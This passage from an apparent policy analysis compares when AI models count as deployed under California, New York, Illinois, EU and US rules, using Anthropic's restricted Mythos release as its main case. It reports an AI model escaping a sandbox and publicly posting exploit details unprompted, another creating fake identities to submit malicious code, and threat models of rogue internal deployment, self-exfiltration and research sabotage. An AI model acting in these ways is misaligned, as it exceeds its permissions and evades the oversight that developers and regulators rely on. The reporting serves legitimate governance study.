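A partner that pays for early access and reports bugs is a third party using the model. Its bug reports are useful, but most business customers report bugs too, and the partner is paying for the model's output. The developer could try to improve its position by calling the contract an "evaluation agreement" and giving a discount. But payment isn't part of the definition, so a discount would only weaken one piece of evidence about purpose.

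The statute does not make clear whether a developer's affiliates are third parties. It defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, but uses the term only to add up revenue. On one reading, affiliates are third parties because the legislature wrote "together with its affiliates" elsewhere but left the phrase out of the definition of "deploy". On the other, they are not, because companies under common control form one enterprise and a third party is someone outside it. The answer matters mostly for use within a corporate group, since outsiders have access on either reading once a parent company puts the model into a public product. Until then, on the second reading, a group with 100,000 employees could use the model at work without that use counting as deployment.

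Anonymous testing on a public comparison site probably falls within the exclusion, since voting on answers is a form of evaluation. The exclusion doesn't limit how many people may take part or for how long, and the developer doesn't have to tell any authority that it is relying on the exclusion. In these respects, the exclusion is much looser than the US rules for investigational devices.

### What a developer owes on deployment

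The transparency report due on deployment can be part of a model card. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

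The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer can publish it and open the model to the public at the same time. A report published then can help customers decide whether to use the model, but nobody outside the company has time to read it and object before the release.

SB 53 also doesn't require a model to pass any test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for legislators, describes the bill as "very light-touch" and says it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could report that its model gives substantial help with biological weapons and release it the same day without breaching the publication rule.

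SB 53 constrains deployment indirectly by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. If the company promises in its framework to withhold a model above some threshold, the state can enforce that promise. But the company writes the framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks are vague about these steps. SB 53 therefore creates a legal gate only where the company's framework is strict.

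Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law classes as large. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section.

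### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York first adopted a much stronger rule. The version the governor signed in December 2025, archived as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined "deploy" to cover both a developer's own use of a model and making it "foreseeably available" to others, with exceptions for development, evaluation and legal compliance. A large developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model, and could not deploy it if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

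That ban was an evaluation gate with a standard to meet, although the standard was only "unreasonable risk". The governor had already negotiated a replacement with legislators, and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, drops the ban, and its definition of "deploy" no longer covers the developer's own use. The definition and its exclusion now match California's, as do the required contents of the transparency report and the requirement to publish it "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million.

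New York added one advance condition, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company and its offices, owners and contacts. The act lists no safety information among the statement's contents, so the condition doesn't serve as an evaluation gate. A company renews the statement every two years or when its details change, so a new model doesn't necessarily require a new one.

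Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds "researching" to California's exemption from the definition of deployment, so the exemption covers access given mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". Another Illinois bill, *HB4799*, kept California's wording of only "developing" and "evaluating", so the extra word was not simply part of a shared template. Its effect should be limited because the research has to be about the model, which rules out a biologist using the model to study proteins. Still, a developer that gives 5,000 academics free access could describe the programme as research on how scientists use the model, and that description would be harder to reject in Illinois than in California.

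The bigger difference in Illinois is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this requirement and says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit covers compliance with the section containing the reporting duty. The auditor may see whatever material is reasonably necessary, which should let them ask why a company treated a public beta as evaluation and published no report for it. In California, an outsider would have to persuade the Attorney General to investigate.

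Congress has not passed a general frontier AI law with its own definition of deployment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors. Licensing the auditors would change who checks a developer's work but would not by itself change when that work is due. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is closer to an evaluation gate. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

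No public enforcement action appears to have depended on the meaning of "deploy" in any of these state laws. In the best-known allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework, but nobody disputed that it had deployed the model. Companies may also be avoiding disputes over the term by publishing cards for their previews, as Google did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A dispute is more likely over a trial without a card, but outsiders may never hear of a small trial.

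### Placing a model on the European market

The EU AI Act applies most of its rules on general-purpose models to providers that place a model on the Union market, rather than using deployment as the trigger. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first time a provider makes the model available there. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

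Free supply therefore counts, and the definition has no exception for unfinished products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list typical ways of placing a model on the market, including offering it through an API, putting it into a web chatbot or mobile app, uploading it for download and copying it onto a customer's own computers. Internal use also counts in some cases. None of the examples depends on a minimum number of users or on what the developer calls the release. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, and the Commission expects to judge each case on its facts, but they set out the interpretation it will use for enforcement.

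The word "first" also matters because the Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, including any later development by the same provider. A provider that releases a preview in March and a finished version in June therefore can't claim June as the date of placing on the market. Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro on the market on 25 March 2025 if anyone in the EU could use it that day, through the API or a subscription.

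Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing or development on a model before the provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Both exclusions end when the model is placed on the market, so neither helps much in deciding when that happens. A provider that calls its public beta research still has to show that the beta wasn't commercial supply, which would have ended the exclusion.

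Much therefore depends on the meaning of "commercial activity". The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, which describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. It suggests considering how regularly the supplier provides the product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Purpose therefore matters in the EU too, though it carries much less weight than in California. The Blue Guide also doesn't treat handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. By analogy, a provider can give red-teamers an unfinished model under a testing contract without triggering the rules.

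The research exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 60 lets a provider run such a test before market placement under conditions much like those for investigational devices. The provider needs a plan, approval from an authority and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more.

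That scheme covers high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have no equivalent. A public chatbot preview looks like a real-world test because the chatbot is a system and its users are real. The provider therefore probably can't rely on the research exclusion. Losing the exclusion brings the activity within the Act, but the duties on the underlying model still depend on whether the model has been placed on the market. The guidelines' examples strongly suggest that a commercial developer's preview counts as market placement.

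Most previews therefore fall inside the EU rules:

- A public preview that people in the EU can use is inside, whether it is free or paid.
- A private preview for a business in the EU is normally inside as well. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market when its developer first makes it available there to a company that will build on it, however few such companies there are. Limited releases like that of Anthropic's Mythos are harder to classify when the partners are mostly elsewhere.
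- A preview offered only outside the EU is outside the rules. But if a foreign company builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the model reaches the market then. The original developer remains responsible unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the responsibility passes to the company selling the product.
- Anonymous testing on a comparison site could go either way. The site is a web chatbot that Europeans can use, and the developer is a business measuring a future product. On the other hand, the developer could compare the entry to a pre-production unit sent out for testing.

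### The Safety and Security Model Report

The heaviest EU duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Because providers plan their computing in advance, this notice can be due before training has finished, long before anyone outside the company uses the model.

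The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to meet the other duties. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. They must then explain their decision in a Safety and Security Model Report and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, access to it by the time they place the model on the market.

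A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline, but it must first provide an interim report explaining why it is going ahead and describing any important changes in the risks. A model can therefore be in public use for three weeks before the regulator sees the detailed evidence. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after release. Under this rule, that would have been one day too late, and Google would also have needed to submit an interim report at release.

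The Code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring that a model pass a test before release. A signatory that finds the risks unacceptable must not release the model. But the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Code's requirements, and is the first to judge whether the model meets them. The regulator doesn't have to approve the report before the release. The public may see less than the regulator does, because the Code calls for published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

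Providers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's duties and show compliance some other way. The Commission warns in its guidelines that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and request measures that include recalling a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine so far appears to have depended on when a provider placed a model on the market.

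That date could matter soon because a transitional rule gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the market before 2 August 2025. A provider that launched a preview in July 2025 and the finished version that September would now want to argue that the preview was the market launch, because that would give it two years to comply. Google doesn't need this argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since both its experimental release and its general availability came before the cutoff.

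### Purpose of access or commercial supply

The two approaches agree on the simplest cases and differ on several others.

| Who gets access | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers under contract | Not deployed | Probably not on the market |
| Visitors to an anonymous comparison site | Probably not deployed | Unclear |
| Millions of users of a free beta that collects feedback | Deployed, though the developer could argue otherwise | On the market |
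| A paying partner that reports bugs | Deployed | On the market, if the partner is in the EU |
| An affiliate using the model internally | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anyone who downloads weights that a university publishes free | Deployed | Possibly not on the market |

Commercial supply is easier to check from outside a company than the reasons for it, which are in internal documents and can change. A regulator can see, for example, that a company has opened an API in France. The developer of an experimental model has little to gain in the EU from describing its users as testers, though that description could decide the case in California.

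California's approach has an advantage for noncommercial releases, which can also be dangerous. A university that publishes a model's weights has made them available to third parties whatever its motives, but in the EU it could argue that it wasn't engaged in commercial activity. Few universities can train a model large enough for this to matter, but a government laboratory or a wealthy foundation might.

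California's definition also has no geographical limit. A trial on users in India, like Microsoft's with the early GPT-4, would count as making a model available to third parties, although a court might doubt how far a state can regulate conduct abroad. The EU rules generally do not apply until the model reaches the Union. A developer could offer a preview to 100 million Americans in March and to Europeans in June. Its California report would be due in March and its EU Model Report in June. Until June, the only safety document that either law required at release might be a summary that the developer wrote and published on the day of the American launch.

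## Releases limited to selected partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given about 50 outside organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. If deployment means general availability, Anthropic never deployed Mythos Preview, and no duty tied to deployment applied to it. Under California's definition, Anthropic did deploy it, because outside organisations were using the model for their own work. The choice of definition matters most for dangerous models, because developers have the most reason to restrict them.

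### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

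This release doesn't fit easily into California's exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The partners were evaluating their own software rather than the model, and Anthropic had already set a price for use after the credits ran out.

Anthropic's wording is inconsistent on whether Claude Mythos Preview has been released. In the model's system card, Anthropic writes both that "the model has not been released" and that it decided "to release the model to a small number of partners". In a separate report on alignment risk, it calls the arrangement a "limited-release research preview". Amazon Web Services, which offers the model to approved customers, gives 7 April as the "launch date" in its document *Claude Mythos Preview*.

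Anthropic published a full system card anyway, which it had never done before for a model it wasn't selling to the general public. But the card came out with the April announcement, when many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". California's exception covers those weeks if they were a trial of the model, but the card was late if the partners were already using the model to secure their software. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear which the partners were doing.

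Anthropic also disclosed that it had shared earlier versions with "some external pilot users". All the severe incidents of reckless behaviour in the card involved earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and message the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked.

### Outside tests and their timing

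Before the Mythos Preview announcement, two independent groups, METR and Epoch AI, tested the model, and Anthropic gave it to government organisations to test for cyber, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks.

The most detailed public results are in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. The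 simulated networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

The institute published these results after the announcement. It probably did some of the testing earlier, because the system card describes unnamed outside testers getting very similar results from an early snapshot of the model.

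The results were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, also called Mythos Preview. It finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Any partner that received this checkpoint had a stronger model than the one described in the April card.

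The institute found a more serious problem in the next version, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected users. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities during a July test and used them to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Selected organisations had had access since June, so the evaluation came too late to inform the decision to grant them access, but it came while the model still had few users.

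### The leak of Mythos Preview

Keeping unvetted people out mattered more than usual for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had relaxed its other protections. Anthropic said in the system card that it planned to block prohibited cyber requests, and most high-risk ones, in generally available models with strong cyber skills. For Glasswing partners, it ran software that detected such requests but did not block them, so that defenders could work freely. An intruder would get a less restricted model than an ordinary customer of a later public version would.

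A handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Anthropic's Mythos model without authorization on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company. They reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

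David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A few large companies can employ more users than many public betas attract, so a release to "about 50 organisations" is not necessarily a small trial. A safety evaluation for a limited release should assume that some unvetted people will reach the model.

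### Europe's claim to a model not offered there

Mythos Preview could find flaws in software that European banks and governments use, whether or not any European had access to it. The European Commission asked for access for weeks in spring 2026. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. OpenAI was meanwhile offering European authorities its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Of eight national agencies that Politico asked, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder.

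The Commission based its claim on the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier argued that the Code requires signatories to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. But the Code is only a way of complying with the AI Act, whose main duties on general-purpose models depend on a model being placed on the EU market. Regnier's argument supports asking Anthropic about its risk assessment, but gives the Commission much less basis for demanding the model itself.

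The Act also covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that this could include even a system that a developer runs only internally. On that reading, the Act might cover Mythos Preview once Europeans installed a software patch it had written. But this provision applies to AI systems, while the duty to evaluate systemic risks applies to models. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considered the provision and found it unclear whether the Act would reach a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. CMS also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before market placement. That is less convincing, since partners were using the model to secure real products.

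A partner in the EU would have given the Commission a much stronger claim, because supplying a model to even one European business normally places that model on the market. None of the 11 outside partners that Anthropic named has its headquarters in the EU, and Amazon lists the model only in its Virginia and Melbourne data-centre regions. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries but did not name the countries. If any of these organisations was an EU company and received access, Anthropic probably owed the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report from that point.

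LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported Regnier as saying that the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. Access eventually came through negotiation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the original announcement, but had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Techzine reported that even then, ENISA could use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

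Anthropic was partly responsible for the delay, but the US government also opposed wider access in the spring and restricted exports in June. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, also told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. Unlike the AI Office, the British institute had a track record. Choosing testers this way is sensible for a company, but it lets the company decide which regulators may examine its model.

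### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could let the US government use a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".

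Many reports, such as O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describe the government's access under the order as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that such descriptions are mistaken. The order's text supports that argument, since it places the government's access before the limited-access release, not just before the public one.

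Mythos Preview had no public release, so a window counted back from one would never have opened. If the partners started using the model on 17 March, three weeks before the announcement, a 30-day window counted back from that date would have opened on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic made an early version available to its own staff.

The order therefore puts its gate earlier than California does, but requires very little there. It doesn't require the developer to evaluate anything or the government to reach a verdict, and "up to 30 days" could mean one day. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

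Three important terms are missing:

- The threshold for a covered model is classified. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a secret benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer can ask, but it can't work out the answer from the order. A model that was dangerous only in biology would apparently fall outside.
- The order has no definition of a "trusted partner". Developers "collaborate" with the government to select them, with no stated criteria.
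- The partners' early access has no maximum length. Just Security points out that a model could stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

The framework was due by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that roughly 100 organisations have approved access and that the government has published no eligibility criteria. De Mooy accepts the case for reviewing powerful models before release and keeping some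 tests secret, but argues that the government could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Export rules for encryption similarly set public limits on key length while keeping assessment methods classified. De Mooy also proposes that a model's release go ahead by default when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it.

### GPT-5.6 and the June export controls

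The government intervened in two releases before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. On 26 June the department let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline until the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Mythos 5's earlier return suggests that officials trusted the choice of users more than the safeguards.

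Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. O'Brien describes the customers as approved by the administration, while OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The company said the model did not cross its own threshold for cyber risk. It complied with the request but objected that this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default".

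On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which OpenAI carried out that month. Altman then called the negotiations "a very productive process". According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. De Mooy notes that it remained unclear when the review period had begun, what could have extended it and what would have happened when it expired.

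Critics called this licensing without a law. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI, having seen that example, gave way two weeks later. The think tank concedes that the action itself may have been legitimate, but objects to the secret standards and the lack of a congressional mandate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

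The White House's denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's account, in which a government request changed the launch on the day it was due. For OpenAI, the process worked much like a licence. OpenAI didn't refuse the request, so it is less certain whether the process would bind a developer that did. Just Security expects courts to block any mandatory permit system that has no basis in statute, but a company might not want to spend months in court while its new model went unsold.

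### The case for and against small releases

Limited access to Mythos Preview helped defenders. Anthropic reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla alone used the model to identify and patch 271 in Firefox. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so a head start for defenders was worth having. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, notes that European guidance on systemic risk also recommends staged access and vetted users.

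A head start helps defenders only if they can fix what they find, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools eventually. Until they all have access, whoever picks the partners decides which of them can protect themselves first. JPMorganChase had access to Mythos Preview in April, while European banks could not use it to test their defences. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates a "bottleneck for access to this power".

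A government that chooses the partners can abuse that power for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines one party's national committee getting a new model before an election while the other party's does not. A company has commercial reasons to favour its customers and investors. The EU may face the same problem. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the EU's AI Office director told the European Parliament in July that a new EU plan would help organise access and the choice of trusted users. Published selection criteria would help in every case. Anthropic gave a rough criterion for its June expansion when it estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

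Restricted access can also become permanent. Amazon still listed Mythos Preview as a preview in September, and in October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into one tier of a standing programme for security professionals. As with Gemini 2.0 Pro, a duty that begins only at general availability may never apply.

The better time to require evaluations is before an outside partner first uses the model for its own work. A small user base justifies lighter testing for some risks. Anthropic reasonably treated evaluations of ordinary conversation, such as user wellbeing and political bias, as less relevant to Mythos Preview and put them in an appendix. Cyber risk doesn't shrink in the same way, because one intruder with the model could do serious damage. The developer should therefore complete the dangerous-capability evaluations before the first partner starts work, even if it gives the details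 only to an authority at that point and publishes them after the partners have patched their software.

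## Evaluation before use inside the company

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. An evaluation gate at the point when the first outside partner got access would have come too late to cover this use. An earlier gate would have to attach to internal use, which is when a developer's own staff or systems use a model for work other than testing it.

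*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that internal use varies widely. A legal department might use a model to draft documents, while AI agents elsewhere in the company carry out research with little supervision. The company may release the model later or never release it.

Use differs from testing in what happens to the model's output. A tester who asks a model to fix a bug scores the answer and throws it away, while an engineer who makes the same request puts the fix into the company's code, where it stays even if the company later withdraws the model.

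### Risks that need no release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can harm the public while only its developer has it. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights off the company's computers. These risks make testing just before release less suitable for AI models than for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer.

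A model used for AI research could also pass on a flaw to a successor it helps build, or plant one deliberately. The successor might then reach the public even if the first model never did.

An evaluation before internal use does little to prevent theft, because the weights can be stolen as soon as the developer saves them. METR notes that switching a model off ends the risks of using it, but the weights remain worth stealing. Security therefore has to be strong before training produces a dangerous model, so the developer has to forecast what the model will be able to do. The other risks depend on who uses the model and which company systems it can reach, and an evaluation can help the developer decide both. METR said developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities "before widespread internal usage".

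METR later examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the companies' own agents had a reason to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working unknown to any human, and were capable of launching one. This judgement does not establish that any agents had done so.

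Testing only the final checkpoint can also miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught several recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier. Apollo wants companies to give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, roughly the same access as an employee. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing holds no matter who does the testing.

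### How far internal models run ahead

Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, though some of that time was spent on testing. More recently, Anthropic's staff got the early Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public got Fable 5 in June 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts Anthropic's internal and public models, dating each internal version from when most employees could use it. Brinton used the chart in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* to calculate the gap between the best internal and public models for each day from late February to late September. The internal model led by an average of about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The average rises to 5.4 after allowing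 for the period when Fable was offline. Index points have no familiar equivalent, so this is better evidence that the gap persisted than of how much it mattered.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, but METR did publish its main conclusions. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. At double the pace, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

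The lead may now grow in calendar time too. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. Staff can keep using new models in the meantime.

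### What state law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so internal use doesn't trigger it. But the law also requires a large developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally".

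That review is the closest thing in California law to an internal gate, because a large developer must follow its own framework. But the company still decides what the review involves and what result would stop internal use. The statute also doesn't define "extensively". Giving a model to 2,000 staff presumably qualifies, but ten researchers running 50,000 copies could get far more work out of it, so computing time would be a better measure than the number of staff.

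The summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the state may also arrive late. In the hypothetical release, internal use begins on day 5. If the developer had sent its last summary on day 4, the next would be due around day 95, five days before general availability.

New York's original RAISE Act would have gone further, because its safeguard requirement and its ban on unreasonable risk both covered a developer's own use of a model. The amended act relies on published frameworks instead, as California does.

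*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a federal law that would cover more than commercial releases. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Amodei adds that the government should be able to block internal deployments that present an unacceptable risk, in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports that power but expects disputes over its use because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

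### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act doesn't state whether it applies to a model that its developer uses only internally. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, argues that it usually does. The argument begins with Article 2(1), which applies the Act to providers "putting into service" AI systems. Article 3(11) defines that phrase to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives a new coding agent to its staff in Paris has therefore put a system into service, even if no customer sees it. For a developer whose staff are all in San Francisco, the argument would have to rest on other provisions, such as the one covering output used in the EU.

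General-purpose models used only inside the company are harder to bring under the EU AI Act than systems, which combine a model with surrounding software such as a chat window or tools for running code. The Act applies to systems that a provider either places on the market or puts into service, but Article 2(1) mentions only market placement for general-purpose models. This matters because the duty to evaluate for systemic risk applies to models.

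Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) uses Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, to try to bring internal use under the Act. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts the system into service. Staff can do little with a model's weights alone, so nearly every model in serious internal use would qualify.

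But recitals help courts interpret a law and can't create duties by themselves. Recital 97 also has an exception for a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception would probably cover a model that helps the legal department with its filing, but probably not one that writes much of the code for the company's next product, which also poses the greater risk. Pistillo's conclusion is therefore more persuasive for AI research than for internal use in general.

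A developer could still invoke either of two research exceptions:

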